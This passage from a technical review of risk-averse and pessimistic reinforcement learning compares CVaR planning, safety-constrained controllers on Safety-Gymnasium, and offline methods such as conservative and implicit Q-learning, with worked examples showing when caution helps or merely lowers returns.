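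The problem starts in the last period, where the seller must take whatever comes, so the lower decile of waiting is only 2. The seller therefore accepts an offer of 3 in the ninth period. That lowers the value of waiting in the eighth period, where the seller accepts 5, and so on back to the first. Waiting for 19 works much better because the probability of going nine periods without such an offer is 0.76⁹, or about 8.5%, which is just below the 10% that the lower decile allows.

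For the median and the 0.9 quantile, the researchers compared their learner with an approximate best value. Over 2,000 episodes, its total shortfall for the median was 1.15, compared with 9.13 for UCBVI. For the 0.9 quantile, the shortfalls were 0.79 and 2.79. However, the approximate best value for the median seems too low. A seller who holds out for 23 gets a median price of 23, one point more than the seller who maximises the mean. Measured against that median, UCBVI's shortfall would have been about 92. The learner trained for the median may therefore also be further from the best policy than its small shortfall suggests.

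Measuring risk once, on the whole return, avoids this problem but can cause a different kind of needless caution. Rigter and colleagues found it in the method of planning against an imaginary opponent. When the opponent assigns zero probability to a lucky branch, the method plans for the worst case on that branch, even though what happens there may not affect the CVaR.

Suppose a controller has a 0.1 probability of reaching an unlucky branch, where the cost is 10. On the lucky branch, it can choose a sure cost of 9, or a gamble that costs 2 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. The CVaR at 0.1 is 10 either way. A controller that plans for the worst case takes the sure 9, for an overall mean cost of 9.1, but the gamble would lower the mean to about 3.5. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm chooses the policy with the lowest mean cost among those with the best CVaR. It lowered the mean cost in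 all four of their test problems, including road navigation with real traffic data, without worsening the CVaR.

### Estimation errors that look like caution

Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network that can follow different levels of caution without retraining. It keeps a running total of its reward, and a user sets the CVaR level by changing the total's starting value. In a grid of 16 cells, the network could end an episode in a safe cell or in a distant one with a higher average return. The cells around the distant one carried a 2-point penalty half of the time. The researchers trained 30 copies of the network and ran each for 200 episodes at every CVaR level.

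At low levels the agent went to the safe cell, and it went to the risky one more often as the level rose towards the mean. This is the correct pattern, but some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is worse than the safe cell's return and so is not optimal at any level. Errors in the network's predictions sometimes made all actions look equally good. The agent then moved at random, and its running total drifted so far that no action seemed to matter. In a task without a known best policy, an observer could easily mistake an agent that reaches neither goal for an overly cautious one.

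A second grid shows the same confusion more clearly. The agent had to finish as quickly as possible while keeping its total reward above a given floor, with a penalty for each point below it. The best route took three steps and lost about 6 points when the floor was −7, but took five steps and lost none when the floor was 0.

| Reward floor | Steps on the best route | Average steps, penalty of 50 | Average steps, penalty of 500 |
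|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.1 |

The size of the penalty should hardly matter to an agent with accurate predictions, because the best routes stay above the floor. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that the network slightly overestimated the danger of falling below the floor, and that the penalty multiplied this error. They tested this by raising the penalty tenfold, and the detours grew as expected. With a floor of 0, the agent now took detours to collect reward it didn't need. A designer who saw only the longer routes might conclude that the agent was correctly following a stricter safety requirement.

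### What changes in larger tasks

Ávila Pires and colleagues also tried their method on the video game Pong, where the network works from images of the screen. They gave it target scores instead of varying its level of caution. For targets from −4 to 2, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29 points. For a target of 4, the average score was only 2.26, which they attribute to a shortage of high-scoring training examples.

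Even this took considerable adjustment. The researchers cut each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because discounting made later points count for too little. They could reproduce the result only after they also edited the training data so that the network saw each situation with many different past scores. The experiment shows that the method can work with images, but it doesn't measure how much typical performance is lost to caution, because it involves no choice between a safe option and a risky one.

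The small tasks also leave out much of what makes danger hard to recognise. Abdin's planner receives each satellite's failure probability as an input, and Han and colleagues' computed policies for the gambler and the shopkeeper use the exact odds. A robot with a camera has to infer danger from images, and a stricter risk measure may not help if the robot classifies a risky situation as safe.

The exact reference is also lost in more complex tasks. With five satellites there are at most 24 visiting orders to check, but with ten there could be more than 360,000, and a task with continuous movement has no finite list of options. Researchers then have to compare trained controllers with one another, and a low mean may again reflect either caution or poor learning.

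## Simulation benchmarks: when the lower tail can be protected

Most tests of cautious controllers use simulated robots on shared benchmark tasks. Nobody knows the best possible policy for these tasks, but a safety budget provides a fixed standard. Researchers can check whether a controller's bad episodes stay within the budget, and use its return to measure how much performance it gave up for that protection. In October 2026 Tetteh and Fleming applied this standard to nine tasks. They found controllers that kept their bad episodes within the budget and still earned high returns on tasks where a simulated body had to run without speeding. They found no controller that kept its bad episodes within the budget on tasks where a robot had to find its way past hazards.

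### The tasks and the test

The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated control problems. In the five navigation tasks, a small robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push an object in an area scattered with hazards. The layout changes between episodes, and every step that breaks a safety rule adds to the episode's cost. In the four locomotion tasks, a simulated body (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d or Ant) earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and its total cost should not exceed 25.

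After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each controller for 100 episodes and averaged its ten highest episode costs. This average, the tail cost, is CVaR at level 0.1. They call a controller tail-safe if its tail cost is at most 25.

### Navigation: less return and no more safety

Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard algorithms, which limit only the mean cost, on three of the navigation tasks. All five had tail costs over budget, by factors of 4.4 to 18.2. On PointGoal1, the only task where all five were compared, three algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs of around 50 and tail costs of 110 to 134 were both over budget. Constrained policy optimization met the budget on average but not in the tail, and had a return of only 2.9.

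They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on two tasks. The first predicts whether the robot can still avoid danger and, where it can't, ignores the task and tries only to limit violations. The second gives the controller its remaining budget as an input and replaces its reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. The third adjusts the penalty on cost according to how bad the worst recent episodes were. The fourth predicts a distribution of future costs for each action and penalises the upper end.

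All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 controllers with full evaluations on PointGoal1 was tail-safe.

A controller that makes no progress on its task can still be dangerous. On PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian, which raises its penalty while the mean cost is over budget, had a return of −0.2, a mean cost of 55 and a tail cost of 475. The worst 10% of episodes therefore accounted for 86% of the total cost. A robot that hardly moves could produce this pattern if it usually stays clear of hazards but sometimes stops inside one, where each step adds to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may also lie where the robot has to go, in which case a penalty for entering them also discourages the robot from doing the task.

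### Locomotion: safe tails at a modest price

Tetteh and Fleming built a controller called OQ-SAC, which penalises each action by the average of the highest quarter of its predicted costs and explores optimistically during training. Their main comparison is with SAC-Lagrangian and with PPO-Lagrangian, which applies the same kind of penalty to another standard algorithm. Each cell in the table gives the return, then the tail cost.

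| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, after half as much training as PPO-Lagrangian, its reward was 9% lower and its tail cost was 0, compared with 581 for PPO-Lagrangian.

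On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a designer can protect the tail with an ordinary penalty on the mean cost, provided that it is strict enough. When Tetteh and Fleming penalised the mean of the predicted costs instead of the highest quarter, the controller was still tail-safe in every run on both tasks, and its return on Hopper rose to 1,246. Even SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah when they trained it for a mean cost of 10 instead of 25, although its return was only 1,693 and they tried this in a single run.

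The right strictness varies from task to task. WCSAC, an older method that penalises an estimate of the worst 10% of costs, did well on HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,756 and a tail cost of 0. The same penalty weight was far too cautious on Ant, where the tail was safe but the return was −683, and gave too little protection on Hopper, where the return was 1,016 and the tail cost was 180.

### How often safe episodes succeed

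Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often an episode is both safe and successful. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% were within budget, and their median return was 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

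Part of this explanation follows from the definition of a safe tail. If ten of the 100 episodes have costs above 25, the average of the worst ten is above 25 too. A tail-safe controller therefore has to stay within budget in at least 91 episodes, whatever method produced it. It remains an open question whether a controller can do that on a given task and still achieve a good return.

To explore this, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 while keeping the penalty fixed.

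| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, the controller was one episode short of the minimum of 91. A slightly higher penalty might have made it tail-safe while preserving most of its return, but the experiment didn't include one. With two hazards, the robot stayed within budget on 94 episodes but earned no return, and the other six episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. Each row comes from a single training run, so the two-hazard result may just reflect a run that went wrong.

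Tetteh and Fleming also point out that they can't separate the effect of the type of task from that of the structure of its costs. The tail was safe in every locomotion task and in no navigation task. The speed limit in locomotion applies to something the controller governs directly and in the same way in every episode, whereas the hazards in navigation appear in new places each time. This difference could be responsible, but so could some other feature of navigation.

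The *BCPPO* experiments use similar tasks but replace the hazard count with a small penalty for large actions and an occasional spike in cost when the robot's sensor readings are unusually large. The researchers trained seven algorithms on three navigation and two locomotion tasks, with five runs of each, and measured cost per step. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian with a variant that gives extra weight to the highest-cost sampled episodes. Each cell again gives the return and then the tail cost, here the average over the worst 5%.

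| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Extra weight on costly episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 18.8 / 2.01 | 17.1 / 0.05 |
| Button1 | 14.8 / 1.35 | 14.2 / 0.28 |
| Hopper | 3,498 / 0.099 | 607 / 0.009 |
| Ant | 3,943 / 0.540 | 910 / 0.067 |

This is roughly the reverse of what Tetteh and Fleming found. The tails in the navigation tasks shrank by 80% or more with little loss of return, so tail control is possible in navigation when the robot can avoid the costs on its way to the goal.

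The locomotion results are weaker evidence that caution reduced returns. On Hopper, WCSAC had a return of 3,129 with a tail cost of 0.016, so a low tail cost did not require a return as low as 607. On Ant, the researchers' own method had a low return of 1,287, but its safety penalty was active in only 0.1% of the recorded updates, so weaker training is a likelier cause than caution. The tail figures are also rough, because each controller had 20 test episodes and the worst 5% is therefore a single episode.

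### Robots that can fall

A task can have a dangerous lower tail without any explicit safety cost. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, added a pessimistic step to PPO and trained it to run with three simulated bodies, using only the ordinary reward. Ant and Walker2d can fall, which ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, much as a destroyed delivery robot loses its future deliveries. On both, the pessimistic version fell less often and learned faster. HalfCheetah has no failure state in this version of the task, and there the change made little difference. (In Tetteh and Fleming's version, the speed limit gave it something to violate.)

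The method is pessimistic about the policy itself. Before each update, it finds a small change to the policy's parameters that would make performance worse. It then asks which direction of change would most improve this worse policy, and moves the original policy in that direction. Mani and colleagues work out the effect for a simple policy whose actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let a be an action's distance from the policy's usual choice, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average action. The ordinary update has size A × a, and the pessimistic one has size

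A × d × exp((a² − d²)/2),

where d is a − ρ for a bad action and a + ρ for a good one, and ρ sets the strength of the pessimism.

With ρ at 0.1, actions one standard deviation from the usual choice change the policy about 1% less than they normally would, whether they are good or bad. At three standard deviations, a bad action changes the policy 30% more than it normally would, and a good one 24% less. The robot therefore learns faster from rare mistakes than from rare successes.

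Mani and colleagues also added the method to several existing safe-learning algorithms and tested it on two navigation tasks and two running tasks, all with explicit safety costs. It improved safety, return or both in every case. On Ant, it lowered the 95th percentile of episode cost. On Walker2d, it lowered the 80th percentile, but the 95th stayed near 1, the cost of one fall, so the robot still fell in at least roughly 5% of episodes. They did not test whether the navigation controllers kept their worst tenth of episodes within a budget, so the navigation gains don't contradict Tetteh and Fleming.

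Applying the same idea only to the value estimates did not make exploration safer, and sometimes raised costs. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Making the pessimistic step too large also destabilized training and lowered performance, because the worsened policy no longer resembled the one that collected the data.

Their interpretation of the method as pessimism about limited data is shaky. Such pessimism should fade as data accumulate, but under their formula, a typical fixed setting corresponds to planning for the worst 8% of plausible policies after 10,000 independent samples and for a far more extreme case after a million. A version whose pessimism does fade also beat the ordinary algorithm, and it performed well whether it planned for the worst 1% or the worst 40%. The extra weight on rare mistakes may therefore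 matter more than measuring uncertainty accurately.

The comparison with HalfCheetah supports the idea that pessimism helps when there are failures to avoid, but the three bodies differ in other ways too. A cleaner test would train the same body with and without the rule that a fall ends the episode.

### Caution aimed at the wrong thing

Some controllers described as conservative give up return without protecting the lower tail. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (Patel and Ruszczyński, 2026) simulates an underwater robot that collects data at several points and delivers them at transmission points. The penalty for moving is larger when the robot carries more undelivered data, and in some tests each step could also destroy the robot. The main decision is whether to deliver now or collect more first.

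The experiment compared three policies in 300 new environments. The first maximises mean reward. The second, which is mildly risk-averse, draws two possible next states at each step of training and plans for the worse one. The third follows a fixed threshold rule. The measure of risk is the upper semideviation, which averages how far losses exceed the policy's own mean loss and counts better-than-average results as zero. Each cell in the table gives the mean reward, then the semideviation.

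| Policy | No crashes | 5% chance of a crash per step | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 229 / 742 | 127 / 211 | 38 / 122 |
| Mildly risk-averse | 220 / 719 | 129 / 186 | 52 / 112 |
| Threshold rule | 62 / 805 | −67 / 212 | −98 / 119 |

Without crashes, the threshold rule lowered the mean from 229 to 62 and increased the semideviation. With crashes, it earned far less than either learned policy, and its semideviation was about the same as the risk-neutral policy's. Because semideviation measures deviation from each policy's own mean, a similar semideviation around a much lower mean suggests that the threshold rule's bad outcomes were much worse.

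Patel and Ruszczyński call the threshold rule conservative without being risk-averse. Its formula suggests that it may not even be conservative. The robot delivers if the distance to the next collection point is at least

threshold × distance to the nearest transmission point / amount of data carried.

Raising the threshold therefore makes the robot carry its load for longer before delivering. They identify long journeys with a full load as the main source of large losses, and the risk-averse policy avoids such journeys by delivering sooner.

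A penalty can also target a measure of risk that doesn't match the user's concern. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to adjust a heater's current and voltage in a simulated factory for superconducting wire. A model fitted to 58,240 sensor measurements predicts the wire's quality, which determines the reward. Noise increases near the heater's limits and after abrupt adjustments. They penalised variability with five weights and tested each in 400 episodes.

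| Penalty weight | Mean return | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Increasing the weight to 0.01 cut the standard deviation by 63%, but at a weight of 1, the largest penalty, it rose again. A weight of 1 still gave a higher mean return than 0.01 and the best average in the worst tenth of episodes, although Panda and colleagues describe it as counterproductive for both average performance and consistency. A manufacturer should prefer a weight of 1 if it is worried about bad runs, and choose 0.01 only if it wants every run to be alike.

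The extra spread at the largest weight seems to come mostly from good episodes. The worst tenth of episodes averaged only 4.6 below the mean, whereas they would average 7.3 below it if returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.16.

Panda and colleagues estimate variability from how much the learner's value estimates fluctuate during training. They also tried measuring disagreement between several copies of the estimates, which reflects ignorance more than chance. With a penalty weight of 0.01, this version raised the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55, and it needed a weight of 0.1 to reduce the standard deviation by 44%. They attribute this to almost all the risk in the simulated factory coming from random noise, so that a penalty on ignorance does little to guide the controller.

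Caution appears to sacrifice less average return in their other test problem, where a robot crosses a grid with a region of random rewards that average the same as the rewards in the safe cells around it. The penalty reduced the variance of returns by 83% with little change in the mean. This is a good test of whether a learner can detect variability, but the robot gives up almost no average reward by taking the safe route.

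### When caution raises the average

No cautious policy can beat the best risk-neutral one on average. So if caution raises the mean in an experiment, either the risk-neutral learner failed to maximize the mean or the test conditions differed from those in training.

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, found such gains in six navigation tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. Their method sorts each batch of complete episodes by total reward and gives the worse episodes more influence on the next update. Moderate pessimism of this kind lowered safety costs and raised total reward. Total reward already includes the costs, so lower costs may account for some of the increase. But when they set a limit on mean cost in advance, the pessimistic learners also earned more reward from the task itself than risk-neutral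 ones.

Markowitz and colleagues attribute the result to better exploration and a constant focus on what the agent does badly. This is plausible in tasks with random layouts, where bad episodes often involve situations the robot hasn't mastered. However, the constraint applied to the mean cost, so the result doesn't show that these controllers kept the cost of their worst episodes within a budget.

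The same year, tests on the video game StarCraft gave mixed results. Risk aversion raised the win rate on one map from 0.82 to 0.98 but lowered it on another from 0.53 to 0.12. When a game can only be won or lost, a policy that wins less often is no better by any measure of the result, even for a player who dislikes risk, so the extra caution on the second map was harmful.

Later work suggests when conservatism will raise the average. Mani and colleagues' pessimistic version of PPO earned more reward on tasks where a fall ends the episode, but gained little on HalfCheetah, where it doesn't. In Patel and Ruszczyński's tests, the mildly risk-averse policy earned 9 points less than the risk-neutral one when there were no crashes, but 2 points more when each step had a 5% chance of a crash and 14 points more when each step had a 10% chance.

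Patel and Ruszczyński did not simulate crashes during training. They accounted for a 5% crash rate only by discounting later rewards, which is exact for a risk-neutral learner but not for a risk-averse one. They attribute the reversal to the link between risk aversion and planning for a faulty model. The direction of the results fits this explanation, but the gains are small compared with the variation between episodes. The standard error of each policy's mean is at least 21 points at the 5% crash rate and at least 12 at the 10% rate. Testing all the policies in the same environments makes the comparison more precise than those figures suggest, but Patel and Ruszczyński don't report how much more.

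## Learning from fixed data: how much pessimism is too much

An offline learner can't check its value estimates by acting, as the learners in the simulation benchmarks could, so its designers lower the estimates that rest on little evidence. Researchers who varied the strength of this pessimism found that a moderate amount often helps and a large amount usually hurts. The level at which it starts to hurt depends on the task, the data and whatever else in the learner already lowers its estimates.

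### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among ten routes, each worth 8. Each of its estimates is right on average but contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. If the robot picks the route with the highest estimate, it picks the one with the largest upward error, and that estimate averages about 11.1.

The error grows over a sequence of decisions because the estimate for each step is based on the highest estimate at the next. With five such choices in a row and new errors at each, the estimate at the start is about 15 too high. A robot that could drive the route would get a worse result than it estimated and lower its estimate, but an offline robot can't make this correction.

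Actions that never appear in the records are especially dangerous. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) gives an example from factory scheduling, where a learner assigns operations to machines and tries to finish all jobs as early as possible. The records show one operation on two machines, with rewards of −3 and −5, but never on a third. Because the records contain no bad results for the third machine, the learner ranks it first, although it is the worst of the three.

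Training can steer a policy towards such actions. Many offline methods train a policy to favour actions with high value estimates, which a separate network learns. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies trained on records of a simulated four-legged robot that moves a ball. One only imitated the records, and the other two were also trained to favour actions with high estimates. Lin and colleagues marked out a region meant to hold 95% of the imitator's actions. About 7% of the imitator's actions fell outside it, compared with 17% and 31% for the other two policies, and the actions outside tended to have higher estimates. Lin and colleagues drew the region on a two-dimensional projection of the actions, so an action outside it may still have some support in the records.

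### Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound,

score = estimate − κ × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimate's error and κ sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose that the robot estimates one route at 10 ± 2 and another at 8 ± 0.2. Their scores are 10 − 2κ and 8 − 0.2κ, so the robot switches to the better-known route when κ exceeds 2/1.8, or about 1.1. With κ at 2, the scores are 6 and 7.6.

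This rule comes with a guarantee. Let Q(a) be the true value of action a, Q̂(a) its estimate and σ(a) the uncertainty. Suppose that every estimate is within κσ(a) of the truth. If a* is the best action and â is the one with the highest score, then

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − κσ(â) ≥ Q̂(a*) − κσ(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2κσ(a*).

The outer steps use the assumption about the errors, and the middle step holds because â has the highest score. The robot therefore loses at most 2κσ(a*) compared with the best action. This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best action, so the records must cover good behaviour but needn't cover everything else. A robot that takes the action with the highest estimate has a weaker guarantee, because its possible loss also depends on the uncertainty about the action it picks. It can choose badly if it overestimates even one poorly known action.

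Jin, Yang and Wang extended the argument to many steps in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). If b(s, a) is the margin that the learner subtracts for action a in state s, then

best possible value − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × E*[Σ b(s, a)],

where E* averages over the episodes that the best policy would produce. At every step the margin must be at least as large as the error in the estimated reward plus next value. If the best policy takes five steps and each has a margin of 0.4, the learned policy is at most 4 worse. If the best policy passes through a state that the records lack, the margin there is so large that the guarantee says almost nothing.

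A larger κ makes the assumption more likely to hold but also increases the possible loss. With normally distributed errors, a κ of about 2.8 keeps all ten of the robot's estimates within their margins 95% of the time. Raising κ to 10 adds at most five percentage points to that probability but more than triples the loss the guarantee allows.

If κ is too large, the robot also needs far more evidence before it chooses the less familiar route. Suppose the uncertainty is 4/√n after n recorded trips, so that ±2 corresponds to 4 trips and ±0.2 to 400. If the average on the less familiar route stays at 10, the robot chooses that route after 12 recorded trips when κ is 2, but only after 101 when κ is 10.

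Knowing the correct uncertainty isn't enough to determine how large κ should be. Suppose the owner knows that routes of this kind are worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 10 ± 2 should then shrink to 9, halfway between the estimate and that average. The less familiar route is still the better choice for an owner who wants the highest average return, and a robot that avoids it gives up an average of 1 per trip. Pessimism is useful if the learner hasn't already made this correction, or if the owner would accept a lower average return for protection against a bad surprise.

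*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) uses the same score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess and a standard deviation for each action. Guo warns that the score is a valid lower confidence bound only under further assumptions. One difficulty is that the model learns from targets that the learner has partly built from its own earlier estimates, not from independent observations of the true values, and these targets can share the same errors. Guo therefore also restricts the learner to actions that the records support.

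### A pessimist with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proved a different kind of guarantee in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and collects the most probable ones until their total probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the policy with the highest average reward in the worst case among those models. Raising the threshold adds models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

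Such an agent might never try unfamiliar actions and so never learn that they are safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it hand control to a mentor, which could be a person or a policy known to be safe. They prove that the agent comes to do at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. With enough pessimism, it is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

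The proof requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and the agent needs far more computing power than any real agent could have. The mentor also provides fresh experience, which an offline learner doesn't get. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the agent's performance, which a very pessimistic agent could meet without ever surpassing the mentor.

### Conservative Q-learning step by step

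Neural networks rarely come with a trustworthy uncertainty for each action. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, does without one. For each recorded decision, training updates the estimate for the recorded action as in ordinary learning. It also lowers the estimates for all available actions, especially the highest, and raises the estimate for the recorded action. Van Remmerden and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

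α × [ln Σ exp Q(a′) − Q(a)] + ordinary prediction error,

where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and α is the weight of the penalty (not a CVaR level). The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest estimate when one action stands out, so the penalty is large when the learner rates some other action far above the recorded one.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single decision. Let T(a) be the value that ordinary learning would give to action a, f(a) its share of the records, and p(a) = exp Q(a)/Σ exp Q(a′). If the prediction error is half the squared difference from T(a), the minimum is at

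Q(a) = T(a) − α × (p(a)/f(a) − 1).

The penalty lowers an action's estimate if the current estimates give the action a larger share, p(a), than its share in the records, f(a), and raises it if p(a) is smaller. For an action with no records, f(a) is zero and nothing counteracts the penalty. If the estimates are stored in a table, that action's estimate would fall without limit, while in a neural network it also depends on the estimates for similar actions.

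The same formula explains how a strong penalty reduces the differences between actions. Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 8, and both appear in the records. The table gives the better action's estimated value minus the other's.

| Penalty weight α | Both actions equally common | Better action in 10% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | −0.66 |
| 10 | 0.18 | −1.86 |
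| 100 | 0.02 | −2.16 |

When the two actions are equally common, their order stays correct but the gap between their estimates almost disappears, so a small error in the network can reverse the order. When the better action is rare, the learner ranks it lower as soon as α exceeds 0.45. As α grows, the gap approaches the logarithm of the ratio of the better action's share of the records to the other's, which is −2.20 here. The estimates then reflect how often someone took each action, so the learner copies the most common one even though the records contain a better one.

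### Where more pessimism stops helping

Lin and colleagues varied α on Cube Double, a task in which a simulated robot arm rearranges two cubes. The success rate rose with α up to 10 and then fell, but the policy stayed closest to the recorded behaviour at an α of 2.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers all the estimates and shrinks the differences between actions, including the differences between well-supported and poorly supported ones. The calculation above shows that this can happen, but they didn't measure the differences in their trained networks. Smaller differences would also explain why the policy stopped moving closer to the recorded behaviour at the highest settings.

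*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning …* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that must adapt to tasks they haven't seen, such as making a simulated cheetah run at a speed the learner has to infer. The learner trains on recorded steps and on steps simulated by a learned model of the world. A penalty lowers the estimated value of actions the current policy takes in the simulated steps and raises the estimated value of recorded actions.

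On two versions of the cheetah task, a penalty weight of 5 gave noticeably lower returns than a weight of 0.5 or 1. The weight made little difference on a task in which a point-shaped robot searches for a goal. When Qian and colleagues removed the penalty altogether, results worsened in many of their eight environments but improved slightly for a hopping robot with varying mass and friction. They suggest that the recorded data for this robot was already informative, so the imagined steps added more error than help.

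Values of α in conservative Q-learning aren't comparable between studies, because α is measured in units of reward. On Cube Double, the learner receives −1 for every step before it reaches the goal, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its value estimates can range over about 100 points.

Both studies report average success or return, not performance in the worst episodes. A stronger penalty might have improved the worst episodes while lowering the average. But the flattening suggests that the learner may no longer have been able to tell good actions from bad ones, in which case there would be no reason to expect it to do better in its worst episodes either.

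### Limiting the choice instead of the estimates

Lin and colleagues propose restricting the actions the learner can choose from, rather than changing the value estimates. They train one network to imitate the actions in the records and another to estimate values. At each decision, the first network generates N candidate actions, and the learner takes the one with the highest estimated value.

The number of proposals, N, controls how conservative the learner is. When N is 1, the learner only imitates. In general, it can make no action more than N times as likely as the imitator does. If an action's estimate is far too high and the imitator proposes that action 1% of the time, the learner will take it in about 4% of decisions when N is 4 and about 28% when N is 32.

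Lin and colleagues tested this on Cube Double using two sets of value estimates. They learned one with implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only from recorded actions, and the other with a method designed for long tasks.

| Proposals per decision | Success, implicit Q-learning | Success, long-task method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 26.1% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 18.7% |
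| 16 | 68.8% | 11.7% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 11.2% |

Choosing at random among 32 proposals succeeded only 6.7% of the time, so the improvement comes from the value estimates. Success is highest at four proposals in both columns. With fewer, the learner is too close to imitation, and with more, it probably finds more actions whose value it overestimates. Too much conservatism reduces success much more than too little here, at least for implicit Q-learning. The success rate is 72 percentage points below the peak with pure imitation and 15 points below it with 32 proposals.

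A designer can change N without retraining either network, but the best value varies widely between tasks. With implicit Q-learning, Lin and colleagues used 16, 1, 2, 1 and 1 proposals for five tasks in the same large maze, and between 4 and 32 for five versions of a puzzle. They picked each number by its average success over the five training runs, so part of the reported advantage may come from selecting lucky results. A designer without a simulator would have to choose N some other way or test it on the real system.

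The method also can't choose an action that the imitator never proposes. If the records contain no good way to do the task, no value of N will produce one.

### Expectiles over recorded actions

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the learner will next take the action with the highest estimated value, even if nobody has tried it. During value learning, Implicit Q-learning (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) uses only the actions recorded in similar states and estimates an expectile of their values, which is the result of penalising squared errors unequally.

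At a level τ of 0.5, the expectile is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best one. Suppose that 90% of the recorded actions in some state are worth 0 and the other 10% are worth 10. The expectile is then

τ/(0.9 − 0.8τ),

or 1 at a τ of 0.5, about 2.1 at 0.7 and 5 at 0.9. A lower expectile is more pessimistic because it gives the learner less credit for being able to repeat the best recorded action. At 0.7, the setting that van Remmerden and colleagues chose for scheduling, a state with a rare action worth 10 counts as worth only 2.1.

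A low level guards against overestimated actions, but it also underestimates actions that really are good. In long tasks this underestimation can build up, because each estimate uses the lowered estimate for the next state. Lin and colleagues attribute a large difference on their puzzle tasks to this effect. Implicit Q-learning with an ordinary trained policy succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 87% for ordinary Q-learning combined with proposals from an imitator.

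Their own results indicate that most of the difference comes from how the learner turned its estimates into actions, not from pessimism in the estimates. With proposals from the same imitator, a policy using the estimates from implicit Q-learning succeeded 84% of the time, almost as often as one using estimates from ordinary Q-learning.

Implicit Q-learning with an imitator averaged 68% across all six environments, compared with about 62% for ordinary Q-learning with an imitator. It did better in four environments and worse in two. Restricting the proposals made ordinary estimates usable, but pessimistic estimates still had some value.

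### Pessimism about whole distributions

The methods so far lower an estimate of the average return, which may not be enough for a risk-averse learner. Suppose a network predicts ten quantiles of the return, and a penalty lowers their average by 2. That drop could come entirely from the highest quantiles. A learner that ranks actions by CVaR, the average return over the worst outcomes, would then still overestimate those outcomes.

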